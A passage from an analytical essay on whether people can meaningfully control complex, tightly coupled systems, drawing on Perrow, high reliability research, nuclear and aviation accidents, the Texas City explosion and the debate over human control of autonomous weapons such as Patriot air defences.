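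The fairness premise is more defensible, but requiring "full" authority is too strict. A driver is responsible for speeding despite having no authority over the design of the brakes. Authority over the part one has to answer for would be enough. But authority is not sufficient for responsibility, and giving people an override and then blaming them for not using it can be as unfair as giving them none. The crew at Three Mile Island could start and stop the pumps as they liked, but they lacked an accurate picture of the reactor. The 737 MAX pilots had switches that could disconnect the motor, but too little time and information to use them well.

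A defender of the conclusion should press the case of Qantas 72. The captain was conscious, he was right, no other aircraft was relying on him to do something else, and for a moment the aircraft did not respond to him. None of the reasons for machine authority at Überlingen or in the F-16 applies to that moment. The remaining reason is that, across the whole fleet, hard limits may save more people from pilots' errors than they injure through computers' errors. That may well be true, and it would justify the limits, but it would not justify holding the captain responsible for the dive.

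## Control by crews and organisations

The captain of Qantas 72 was competing with a computer for control of his aircraft, but most operators also share authority with other people. Control rooms have supervisors, airliners have at least two pilots, and refineries have managers who decide how many operators to employ. Organisations must settle who may make which decisions, and Perrow doubted that any organisation running a complex, tightly coupled system could do this well.

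### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow sets out his reasoning briefly in *Accidents, Normal*. Written as an argument, it runs:

1. In a tightly coupled system, events move fast and in a fixed order, and only the top of the organisation has a complete view. Decisions should therefore be central.
2. In a complex system, trouble starts with small failures that interact unexpectedly, and only the operators close to them can understand what is happening. Decisions should therefore be local.
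3. Some systems, such as nuclear plants, are both complex and tightly coupled.
4. An organisation cannot be fully centralised and fully decentralised at the same time.

Such a system will therefore always lack some of the control it needs. Perrow found that risky organisations usually erred towards centralisation, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He granted that an immediate central response has advantages. He saw no clear solution short of massive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient.

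The first premise credits the top of the organisation with too much knowledge. At Three Mile Island, nobody at any level had a complete view of the reactor. The fourth premise is true but may matter less than it seems, because an organisation can centralise some decisions, leave others to the people on the spot, and change the arrangement from one hour to the next. The dilemma is unavoidable only for a decision that needs both a fast, coordinated response and knowledge that only the people on the spot have.

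### Who decides on a flight deck

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying organisations that seemed to run hazardous technology safely, which Perrow thought very difficult. The group called them high reliability organisations, meaning that they have very few serious accidents because of how they are organised. Its best-known example is the American aircraft carrier.

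*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes an aircraft carrier whose crew largely sets aside its steep military hierarchy during flight operations. Even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to suspend operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior. Officers may review the decision later, but they do not punish a sailor for being wrong. Officers from different units plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing with each other, and someone senior gives a direct order only if they reach an impasse.

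La Porte and Paula Consolini described the changes in authority more fully in a 1991 article. In routine periods, people follow rank and procedure. When the tempo rises, decisions pass to whoever has the relevant skill or knowledge, whatever their rank. In an emergency, everyone carries out a rehearsed response with roles assigned beforehand. This response depends on somebody having anticipated the emergency, so it helps less with a normal accident.

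In *Organizational Culture as a Source of High Reliability* (1987), the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued that an organisation can keep local decisions coordinated by centralising its assumptions instead of its decisions. If everyone has learned to see a situation in the same way, people acting separately will tend to act consistently without waiting for orders. On this view, centralisation happens during training, which removes much of the conflict between the first two premises of Perrow's argument.

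The Berkeley researchers went to sea to study two carriers, the *Carl Vinson* and the *Enterprise*, following them under four captains through training off California and across the Pacific. They watched operations and talked to personnel of all ranks. They admit that they saw only some aspects of the work and call their conclusions preliminary. They also had no carrier with a bad record for comparison.

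The closest Rochlin and colleagues came to a comparison was a ship whose training period the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the researchers report that the risks were visibly higher. This suggests that the good record depends on practice at sea, which is expensive. Practice matters all the more because almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

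Aircraft carrier crews also check each other's work. A landing aircraft catches a cable attached to machinery that the crew must set for the aircraft's weight. As many as a dozen people may be listening as the settings are announced, ready to react to anything unexpected. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the *Enterprise*, involving about a million settings, and no recorded mistake had led to the loss of an aircraft.

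The *Enterprise*'s record is impressive but less conclusive than it sounds. The researchers estimated from experienced crew members' recollections that serious uncorrected errors occurred about once in every million settings across the whole fleet. At that rate, a ship has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million settings without one, so the *Enterprise* could have achieved its record without being unusually reliable or lucky.

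### Whether carriers are a fair test

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that the Berkeley group studied the wrong kind of system to refute Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. They kept aircraft well apart, divided the sky into sectors and limited what passes between sectors. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing, divert an aircraft or cancel flying in bad weather. La Porte and Consolini themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which is nearly the opposite of interactive complexity.

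The objection is persuasive for air traffic control. Rochlin and colleagues make the same point in a footnote, observing that controllers deliberately stay well away from the limits of what is possible. Carriers are a harder case. They also say in the article that nobody on or off the ship knows every task needed to keep the aircraft flying safely. One of the researchers experimented with the model that crews use to plan where aircraft stand, and jammed its deck so badly that a real crew would have had to push an aircraft overboard.

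An aircraft carrier's flight deck is crowded, fast and dangerous, but most of what can go wrong there happens in plain view of people who know what normal operations look like. A jammed deck is visible to them, unlike the loss of coolant at Three Mile Island. So Dulac and colleagues are probably right that the flight deck's safety record does not refute Perrow's theory.

Leveson and colleagues also examine a junior sailor's authority to stop a landing on an aircraft carrier. The sailor's decision can only move the system towards a safe state, and it requires little knowledge of the rest of the ship. It is reasonable to let anyone trip a reactor for the same reason. Leveson and colleagues contrast this with a busy airport, where a pilot who abandons a landing may fly towards an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot should still be free to abandon the landing, but the people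 who design the runways and procedures have to make it safe to do so.

Local decisions can also cause accidents when nobody sees how they combine. Dulac and colleagues cite the 1987 ferry accident at Zeebrugge, Belgium, where different people had made decisions about the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable without knowing how their decisions would affect one another. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it. Giving those people more local authority would not have helped unless they had also learned what the others were doing.

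Watching a successful organisation does not show which of its habits make it successful. *Organizing for Reliability* retells a story about a gun drill that included a step whose purpose nobody could remember, until a veteran of the First World War recognised it as holding the horses. The book suggests that high reliability organisations probably keep some obsolete routines too. It also points out that the original researchers studied parts of larger organisations, and that flight operations may not be typical even of the rest of the carrier.

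The carrier studies nevertheless show that people can safely use local authority when they can see the problem, have practised together, and have a safe action available. These findings do not refute Perrow, but they identify the conditions a designer would have to provide before expecting a crew to take charge.

### Near misses with nuclear weapons

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, compared the two theories by studying the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. This case looked favourable to the high reliability view that good management can prevent normal accidents. The military had never had an accidental nuclear detonation, could train and discipline its people thoroughly, and had strong reasons to put safety first. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to find out how close the military had come to disaster.

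High reliability theory led him to expect that backups would catch failures and that the organisation would learn from its mistakes, while Normal Accident Theory led him to expect that backups would sometimes cause trouble and that people would hide or misread mistakes. He examined which expectations fitted the incidents better.

One of Sagan's cases is a B-52 bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968 while carrying four nuclear bombs. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the crash contaminated the area with plutonium and that the United States ended its airborne alert the next day. Sagan was more interested in the bomber's mission. Thule had a radar to warn of a Soviet missile attack, and the crew was there to watch the base so that, if communications failed, they could report whether the Soviets had destroyed it.

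The bomber was thus a backup for the communications, but it also introduced a new way for the warning system to give a false alarm. If it had crashed on the base and a bomb had detonated, the radar, the communications and the bomber would all have gone silent together, which would have looked just like the attack they were meant to detect. The aircraft came down instead on sea ice several miles from the base, and none of the bombs produced a nuclear explosion.

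On the night of 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

Sagan concluded that Normal Accident Theory explained the record better. His conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons: added safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, tight coupling spreads trouble quickly, and narrow interests within the organisation limit what it learns. Perrow welcomed the point about interests as an addition to his theory. In his summary, safety lost out to group interests, production pressures and "macho" values, so training was often ineffective.

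Sagan's evidence is not conclusive. Leveson and colleagues note that the same near misses can be read as a series of lucky escapes or as proof of a robust system. At Volk Field, a badly wired alarm nearly launched the fighters, but a person with local knowledge and the confidence to act stopped them. A high reliability theorist could count that as a success. Sagan's cases also cannot provide an accident rate, because nobody knows how many alarms the system handled correctly.

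His findings about learning are harder to explain away. High reliability theory depends on organisations learning from small failures, because waiting to learn from large ones would be too dangerous. If people conceal small failures to protect their unit or career, the organisation loses its main source of information about how its parts interact. Babcock & Wilcox had much the same problem with the Kelley memo, though the cause there seems to have been slowness rather than concealment.

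### What nuclear plants changed after Three Mile Island

Reforms after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed how control-room crews responded to trouble. Most earlier emergency procedures began with a diagnosis, which the Three Mile Island crew did not have.

The NRC therefore required new procedures based on symptoms. At plants designed by Westinghouse, for example, crews check six functions in order of priority:

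1. The chain reaction has stopped.
2. The core is being cooled.
3. Something is carrying the heat away.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is intact.
6. There is the right amount of coolant.

If one function is in danger, the procedure tells the crew how to restore it whatever the cause, so they can protect the reactor first and diagnose the failure afterwards. This is a good way to handle complexity because a plant has far too many possible combinations of failures for anyone to write a procedure for each, but those combinations can harm the core in only a few ways.

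The NRC also required a shift technical adviser, someone with engineering training who stands back from the controls and considers the state of the whole plant. The adviser was meant to provide the fresh view that the crew in 1979 had lacked. In 1985 the NRC allowed plants to combine this job with that of a senior operator. An adviser in the combined job has more operating experience but is more likely to share any misunderstanding the crew has about the plant.

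The third change was better simulators. The President's Commission found that the Babcock & Wilcox simulator could not show the water level in the pressurizer rising while the pressure fell, the pattern that misled the crew. In 1987 the NRC made a simulator part of the operators' licensing examination, and most plants acquired a replica of their own control room. Crews can now practise together on a simulator that behaves much like their plant, at least in accidents its programmers have modelled.

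An incident at Davis-Besse in June 1985 gives some idea of how crews performed after the early reforms. The plant, which had narrowly escaped serious trouble in 1977, lost both main and emergency feedwater. One operator made matters worse by pressing the wrong buttons. The relief valve then failed to close fully, as it had at Three Mile Island. According to the NRC's investigation, the operator did not realise this and did not look at the new instrument that would have shown it. But he saw the pressure falling and shut the block valve as a precaution. Meanwhile, colleagues hurried through the plant to restart the emergency pumps by hand, and the core was not damaged.

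The operator corrected a fault he had not diagnosed, as a symptom-based response should allow. The supervisor, however, delayed a drastic cooling method that the procedure called for, because he expected the feedwater to return shortly. He was right, but if the pumps had not restarted, investigators would probably have criticised him for departing from the procedure.

Simulator research shows that crews using such procedures, which work from symptoms, still have trouble when another fault hides the symptom they are looking for. In an international study at Halden in Norway, 14 licensed crews dealt with a burst tube in a steam generator, which lets radioactive coolant leak into the secondary circuit. In the simple version, all but one crew isolated the leak within the 20 minutes allowed. In a harder version, a broken steam line hid the radiation that normally reveals such a leak, and half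 the crews missed a limit of 25 minutes. The study was designed to test predictions of human error, not to compare procedures.

The safety record improved markedly. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when the core at Three Mile Island melted, and have run for more than 4,000 since without another such accident. Industry figures show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from around seven per reactor in 1980 to one or none in a typical year by about 2000. Over the same period, however, owners improved equipment and maintenance, and the industry set up its own inspection body. The figures are good evidence that the changes as a whole worked, but it is hard to tell from them how much the procedures, the advisers or the simulators contributed.

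### Teaching crews to challenge the captain

Better procedures do not help if someone sees the danger and cannot get the person in charge to respond. The US Navy let junior sailors stop a landing, but it had this problem on the submarine USS *Greeneville*, which in 2001 surfaced underneath a Japanese fishing training vessel and sank it, killing nine people. According to a newsletter from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), two crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions, although their jobs required them to, and a culture of reliability had broken down within hours.

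Airlines had begun to tackle this after the crash of United Airlines Flight 173 on 28 December 1978. The DC-8's crew heard a thump as they lowered the landing gear on approach to Portland, Oregon, and a light that should have confirmed the gear's position stayed off. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while he investigated the gear and had the cabin prepared for an emergency landing. The aircraft then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

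The other two members of the flight crew knew how much fuel was left. The flight engineer told the captain that another 15 minutes would leave them really low, but neither the engineer nor the first officer insisted on landing. The NTSB blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to his crew's remarks. It also found that the others had either not fully understood the danger or not successfully communicated it. The crew thus had the necessary information, and for most of that hour they had time to use it, but the captain, who had the authority to act, was concentrating on something else.

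The NTSB recommended training captains to involve their crews and training the other crew members to be assertive. United introduced a full programme in 1981, and other airlines followed. The training became known as crew resource management. Pilots practise dividing the work, stating what they intend to do, and raising a concern more firmly if the captain ignores it. The captain still makes the final decision, but is supposed to hear what the others know first.

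The NTSB later studied 37 major American airline accidents from 1978 to 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part, and found that a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge an error in 31 of them. This is a good reason to train crews to speak up, but it does not show how often such failures happen on flights that land safely, or whether training prevents them.

In 2001, Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts of crew resource management training. They found that pilots generally liked it, learned from it and behaved more as the trainers wanted, but they could not establish whether it made flying safer. Airline accidents are so rare that comparing trained and untrained crews would require an enormous number of flights, and few airlines would agree to leave half their crews untrained. The case for the training is therefore plausible but indirect. It changes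 how crews behave, and the absence of that behaviour has contributed to many accidents.

### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 blew apart about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. A badly made oil pipe had cracked and caused a fire, and a turbine disc had burst. Fragments tore through the wing, cutting wires and fuel lines. The aircraft remained controllable, but David Evans, one of the pilots, later counted 43 fault messages from its monitoring system in the first minute and about ten more after that.

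Five pilots were in the cockpit. Richard de Crespigny was in command, with a first officer and a relief pilot. A check captain was assessing him, and Evans was supervising the check captain. De Crespigny kept control of the aircraft while the first officer worked through the messages and the others checked, calculated and advised. The relief pilot went into the cabin to look at the damage. The crew spent about 50 minutes on the procedures while flying a holding pattern near the airport.

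The crew did not carry out every procedure in the messages. Some involved moving fuel between tanks, and the crew decided against these because they could not be sure the pipes were intact. De Crespigny recalls in his book *QF32* that he eventually stopped trying to keep track of what had failed and asked what was still working. This is close to the reasoning behind the new nuclear procedures, since a pilot can plan a landing without explaining every fault.

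The landing calculation gave no usable answer until the crew corrected the assumption that the runway was wet. It then showed that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. De Crespigny tested how the aircraft handled at low speed, then landed it. Fuel was leaking near the hot brakes and one engine would not shut down, so the crew kept the passengers on board until firefighters had made the area safer, and nobody was injured.

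The crews of United 173 and Qantas 32 both circled near an airport for most of an hour with a technical problem. The three people on the United crew let the problem absorb their captain's attention at Portland, while the five on the Qantas flight divided up a far larger problem over Singapore, so somebody always had time to consider the flight as a whole. Command was just as clear on the Qantas flight, where de Crespigny remained in charge throughout. His crew came close to the combination of central command and local knowledge that the carrier researchers had described.

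Not every well-trained crew could have done the same. Two of the five pilots were there only because of a scheduled check. Perrow associates this kind of lucky surplus with loose coupling, and an airline cannot rely on it. The pilots also had time because the aircraft had plenty of fuel and could still fly, whereas the crew of Air France 447 had only a few minutes.

### The Texas City refinery

In other cases, managers remove much of the operators' control long before an accident begins. On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit that separated liquid hydrocarbons in a tower about 170 feet tall. They pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours while the outlet valve, which should have been open, was shut. The tower overfilled, and liquid escaped through an old vent stack that opened into the air. Vapour from the liquid exploded, killing 15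 people and injuring 180.

The US Chemical Safety Board's 2007 final report on the 2005 Texas City refinery explosion found that the level gauge covered only about the bottom nine feet of the tower. Above that height its reading was meaningless, and it drifted down as the tower filled. Shortly before the explosion it showed about eight feet, when the true level was about 158 feet. A separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The control system displayed flow into and out of the unit on different screens, although Britain's Health and Safety Executive had recommended comparing such flows after the 1994 Milford Haven explosion.

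The operators departed from the start-up procedure by filling the tower above the specified level, and they left the outlet shut. But the Board found that operators had filled the tower beyond the gauge's range in most of the previous 19 start-ups, because a level that fell too low could damage the equipment. Managers had neither corrected the practice nor updated the procedure. The shifts had also not passed on clear instructions about where the liquid should go.

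The Board then asked why the operators were in this position. One person was running the controls for three units, including the one starting up, because the company had eliminated a second post. He had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The supervisor with experience of the unit left during the morning because of a family emergency, and nobody replaced him. BP had cut the refinery's central training staff from 28 people to eight, and had not bought a simulator because of the cost.

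Many of these conditions followed from decisions about money. BP's senior managers had ordered a 25 per cent cut in fixed costs in 1999 and asked for another 25 per cent shortly before the accident. The refinery had considered replacing the vent stack with a flare, which would have burned the escaping vapour safely, but had not done so. All 15 victims were in or near temporary trailers that managers had allowed close to the unit. The Board concluded that cost-cutting, lack of investment and pressure to produce had made the refinery less safe.

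Perrow gives a reason to be careful with such conclusions. *Accidents, Normal* observes that investigators blame the conditions they find after an accident, but nobody examines the plants that had the same conditions and no accident. Many refineries cut costs in those years, and most did not explode. Texas City's managers, however, had repeated evidence of this particular hazard. The same vent stack had released dangerous vapour eight times since 1994, and the company had not investigated most of those releases thoroughly.

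The explosion was therefore closer to a preventable accident than to a normal one. It also shows the limits of training operators to speak up. Anyone in the control room could have asked to stop the start-up, and stopping the feed would have been safe, like abandoning a landing on a carrier. The one person at the controls had the authority to stop and hours in which to do it, but almost nothing in front of him suggested that he should. The gauge showed a low and falling level, and he was tired, busy with other units and without an experienced colleague to question what he saw.

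## Whether anyone can control a failure nobody foresaw

The operator at Texas City could not see the danger, but the same vent stack had already released dangerous vapour eight times, so BP's managers had good reason to expect trouble. A normal accident is a harder case because neither the operators nor the designers anticipated it, and it is not obvious that anyone, at any level, controls the system while it is failing.

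John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) was among the first to connect this problem with the debate on autonomous weapons. In October 2014 he gave a talk in New York on the safety aspects of meaningful human control, subtitled "Catastrophic accidents in complex systems". Scharre (2016) cites the talk and develops the connection in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. He considers only what makes control effective, not what makes it "meaningful" in law or morals. He argues that operators must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does something they did not predict.

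### The sceptical argument

Written out as premises, the worry is short:

1. A person has meaningful control over a system only if they can understand what it is doing in time to change the outcome.
2. Complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail in ways that nobody can understand in time.
3. Therefore, when such a system fails in such a way, nobody has meaningful control over it.

The argument is valid. Its second premise is more or less Perrow's theory. His critics doubt that anyone can measure complexity and coupling well enough to say how often such failures happen, but the argument requires only that they sometimes happen. The first premise is ambiguous, though it looks like common sense, because "understand" has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, a person understands a failure if they know what has gone wrong and why. In the weak sense, they need only recognise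 that something is wrong and know a safe way to respond.

The first premise is false if we use the strong sense. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre explains that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches, an interaction with the environment that the designers had not anticipated. Petrov did not need to know the cause to judge that the warning was false, and the operator at Davis-Besse who shut the block valve in 1985 had not diagnosed his fault either.

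With the weak sense, the first premise is plausible, but the second becomes the stronger claim that people sometimes cannot tell that something is wrong, or cannot find a safe response, before it is too late. The crew at Three Mile Island, for example, knew they were in trouble, but the action they thought safe uncovered the core. Such cases are less common than failures whose cause nobody can work out in time. So the argument holds only in a narrower form, and a sceptic who uses the strong sense in one premise and the weak sense in the other has not proved anything.

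Even the narrower conclusion applies only while the failure is under way. People might still be able to control the harm that follows, what the system can do in the first place, or whether it exists, and there are replies based on each of these possibilities.

### Lifeboats

Dulac and colleagues accept that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, but they think Perrow was too pessimistic about what follows. Engineers can prevent whole classes of accident by analysing hazards instead of individual scenarios. For example, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without listing every way the ship might sink.

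They think Perrow went wrong by considering only one engineering remedy, redundancy. They agree with him that backups add complexity and can cause accidents themselves. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that designers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But designers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to be connected, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong pair. Changes like these often make a system simpler.

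The approach suits software particularly well, because software can cause an accident while working as its programmers intended. Dulac and colleagues give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars. Its legs produced false signals as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated these as a sign that the craft had landed and shut off the engines. Neither the legs nor the software had failed, so a backup for either would not have helped. Designers could have started from the hazard, which was that the engines might stop while the craft was still in the air. They could then have made the software wait for a second sign of landing, such as a low altitude, without having to foresee the false signals from the legs.

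Lifeboats require some foresight. Someone must have anticipated the kind of harm, if not its cause, and the protection has to survive that cause. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had backup generators to cool its reactors if the power failed for any reason, and flood walls 30 feet high. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off the grid and sent waves of more than 40 feet over the walls, which, as Scharre reports, knocked out 12 of the 13 generators. The plant could have coped with an earthquake, a flood or a power cut, but not with all three together.

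This first reply is therefore a good answer to the idea that unforeseen failures can't be controlled, but it does less to show that a person is in control when the failure happens. A lifeboat, for example, helps because somebody decided long before the voyage that the ship should carry one.

### How much damage before somebody can stop it

Scharre gives the operator a larger role. He accepts that operators will often not prevent a failure and may learn of it only afterwards, but they can still limit the damage. A system's "damage potential" is his term for the damage it could do before a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is and how long correction takes. A weapon's damage potential also depends on how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel.

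The American HARM missile and the Harpy both attack radars, but they differ in how long and how widely they search. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so whoever fires it must already know roughly where the enemy radar is. The Harpy can circle for more than two and a half hours over a wide area, looking for any radar that matches its instructions. Suppose both had the same defect and mistook friendly radars for enemy ones. The HARM would attack a friendly radar only if one happened to be in its small search area during its short flight, while the Harpy would have hours to find one.

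The HARM and the Harpy can each destroy only one target, and operators can stop launching them after a mistake. A HARM already in flight will come down within minutes, but a Harpy may be impossible to recall. Scharre then imagines a drone that does the same job as the Harpy but carries several missiles and returns to base. If a person must approve each target, the drone's damage potential is close to the HARM's, but without that requirement it can repeat the same mistake until it runs out of missiles.

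A constructed example shows how much a person contributes. Suppose that a drone carries ten missiles, and that on 1 per cent of its missions a fault makes it choose wrong targets. When the fault is present, every shot is wrong until somebody stops the drone. Let *q* be the chance that the person supervising it notices any given wrong shot and stops it. The second wrong shot happens only if the supervisor missed the first, which has a chance of 1 − *q*. The third happens only if they missed both, and so on. Adding up the ten terms gives the expected number of wrong shots per mission:

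0.01 × (1 − (1 − *q*)^10) / *q*

| Chance of noticing each wrong shot | Expected wrong shots per mission |
|---|---|
| Certain | 0.01 |
| One in two | 0.02 |
| One in three | 0.03 |
| One in ten | 0.065 |
| None | 0.1 |

Even a mediocre supervisor removes most of the expected harm. A person who notices half the errors removes four-fifths of it, and one who notices a third, like the inattentive participants in the gauge-monitoring experiment, removes about 70 per cent. But even a perfect supervisor cannot reduce the expected harm below 0.01, because nobody can notice the first wrong shot until the drone has fired it, so this kind of supervision does not protect the people hit by the first missile.

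Somebody has to intervene before impact to save the people at risk, and needs information that the faulty system doesn't have. Scharre quotes a case from the Kosovo war. In April 1999, an officer in an American F-15E was steering a weapon by camera towards a suspected Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture grew clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. Three seconds was enough because the officer had been watching throughout and had an empty field to aim at.

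### When a whole fleet has the same fault

Suppose now that a hundred of these drones, instead of one, fly at once, each with ten missiles, and that nobody intervenes. On average they will fire ten wrong shots whether their faults are independent or shared, but the errors will be distributed differently. If the faults are independent, there will usually be no more than two faulty drones and twenty wrong shots. If all the drones run the same software and meet the same conditions, 99 operations in a hundred will have no wrong shots, and in the other one all thousand missiles will go astray.

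A military that looked only at the average would find no difference between these fleets, and after fifty operations without an error it might well think the second one safer. Scharre rightly insists that planners add up the potential damage from all weapons of the same type in use at once. He cites eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down because of a shared fault when they crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft.

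Supervisors also help less when the drones share a fault. If each of the hundred drones has its own perfect supervisor, who stops it after one wrong shot, the bad operation still produces a hundred wrong shots. Someone who could halt the entire fleet after the first error could in principle reduce that to one, but only if the other drones have not already fired. Whether one person can stop the whole fleet, and how quickly, therefore matters more than how many people are watching.

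UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) gives reasons to doubt that militaries would always preserve that power. Safety is only one of their aims. A commander who wants to surprise the enemy may prefer radio silence to a link for monitoring a weapon and shutting it down, and the enemy may jam the link anyway. Scharre credits Borrie with pointing out another problem: a weapon that no longer responds to commands is a nuisance even if it never fires, because it keeps everybody, including its owners, out of the area.

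Scharre's reply refutes one sceptical view, that a person who cannot prevent a failure contributes nothing. But the reply holds only if the person can stop the system and stopping it does no great harm in itself, as when a drone holds its fire.

### Control before the system is switched on

If nobody can act during the failure, the people who designed the system or decided where to use it may have controlled it in advance. Wood (2026) defends this view for weapons that nobody can supervise once they are in use. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people define the rules a weapon will follow, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks control has to be meaningful in the policy loop. Armies already accept this for artillery shells and anti-tank mines, which nobody can steer after release.

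His main example is a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. He argues that its users can still control it by keeping it away from building sites or by sending it out at night, when farmers have gone home. They can also restrict it physically. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.

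Only the weapon's physical limits help much against a normal accident. Its single grenade and short range limit the harm whatever goes wrong, as lifeboats do, whereas keeping it away from bulldozers works because its users know that bulldozers confuse it.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, disagree with Wood about where control has to be. They argue that the interaction between person and machine when the weapon is used matters more than control at earlier stages such as research and development. The person using the weapon needs a working knowledge of how the system picks targets, including its known weaknesses, along with enough awareness of the situation and the ability to question what the system reports. Bode and Watts want international law to forbid any weapon that makes these conditions impossible to meet.

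The disagreement is partly about what control is for. If the aim is to limit harm, it makes little difference whether restrictions are imposed during design or during use, and those imposed during design may be more reliable. But if somebody is supposed to judge each use of force, that has to be the operator, because a designer working months earlier cannot know who will be standing next to the target.

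### Doing without the worst systems

Perrow's advice was to stop running the systems that nobody can make safe enough. In *Normal Accidents* he compared each technology's potential for catastrophe with the cost of doing without it. He recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restricting a middle group that included shipping and genetic engineering, and tolerating and improving the rest, such as aircraft and chemical plants. In a passage from the 1999 edition that Scharre quotes, Perrow writes that trying harder to reduce failures will help a great deal, but not enough for some systems. With those, people must "live and die with their risks, shut them down, or radically redesign them".

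This reply accepts the sceptic's conclusion and applies control earlier, in the decision whether to have the system at all. It is the only one of the four that protects people against a kind of harm nobody has thought of. It is also the most expensive, and it brings other harms, since a country that closes its reactors has to get its electricity from other sources that also kill people.

Dulac and colleagues think redesign is possible more often than Perrow suggests. Engineers choose complex, tightly coupled designs because they do more or cost less, but a simpler and looser design can usually meet the same basic goals. They give no figures to support "usually", and the claim is more believable for a chemical plant than for a missile defence that has a few minutes to respond. They add that engineers alone cannot decide how much risk is worth taking for efficiency, because that is a moral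 and political question.

### Whether the demand amounts to a ban

If the sceptical argument is sound, people cannot meaningfully control complex, tightly coupled systems. A rule that people should use only systems they can meaningfully control would then ban these systems rather than set conditions on how people use them.

Wood objects to a similar demand, from campaigning groups such as Article 36 and Human Rights Watch, for human control over *individual attacks*. No weapon that selects its own targets unsupervised can meet this demand, so Wood calls it a disguised ban on such weapons. He also thinks it would rule out too much, including the defences on many ships and vehicles that shoot down incoming missiles without waiting for a person, who would be too slow. Hardly anyone objects to these defences. If each impact counts as an attack, the demand would even exclude simple weapons that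 scatter their warheads over an area.

The demand is less disguised than Wood's phrase implies, since he notes himself that Human Rights Watch has said openly that only a ban can guarantee the control it wants. Showing that a principle would ban something also does not refute it, because some things ought to be banned. The objection does work against people who present the demand as a neutral test that a well-designed autonomous weapon could pass, but define control so that none could. Wood reports that the UN group of experts on these weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political.

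The complaint about covering too much is more serious, especially for the sceptical argument. If people may use a system only when they can understand every possible failure in time, airlines must stop flying, which hardly anybody accepts. People who make this demand must therefore want less than complete control over every failure, or want complete control only where a failure would be terrible, as Perrow did. Scharre's concept of damage potential offers one way to draw that line. By that measure, a defence that covers one ship for a few seconds could be acceptable, while a weapon that searches for targets over a wide area for hours is not.

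### The Patriot shootdowns

Bode and Watts think air defences, which both sides of this argument tend to treat as the acceptable exception, deserve much closer scrutiny. At least 89 countries' forces use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts examined the automatic features of 28 systems. They argue that air defence has quietly lowered the standard for human control, as operators have moved from active control to passive supervision. The American Patriot has the best-documented failures of these systems.

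A Patriot battery tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

On 24 March a Patriot classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot sent a signal asking the aircraft to identify itself as friendly and got no reply. The crew believed the Patriot was under attack, and the Patriot fired. Accounts differ on its firing mode. Scharre says that the operator had to approve the shot and did, but Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes commanders' later precautions in a way that suggests the system was in automatic mode. The next day, a Patriot's radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot fired back and destroyed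 the radar.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until somebody had taken a second look. On 2 April radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion wanted the batteries to prepare and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher would fire as soon as it became ready, and one did. The interceptor hit a nearby US Navy F-18. Hawley believes that its seeker found the aircraft while searching for the target, but Scharre says the reason is still unclear.

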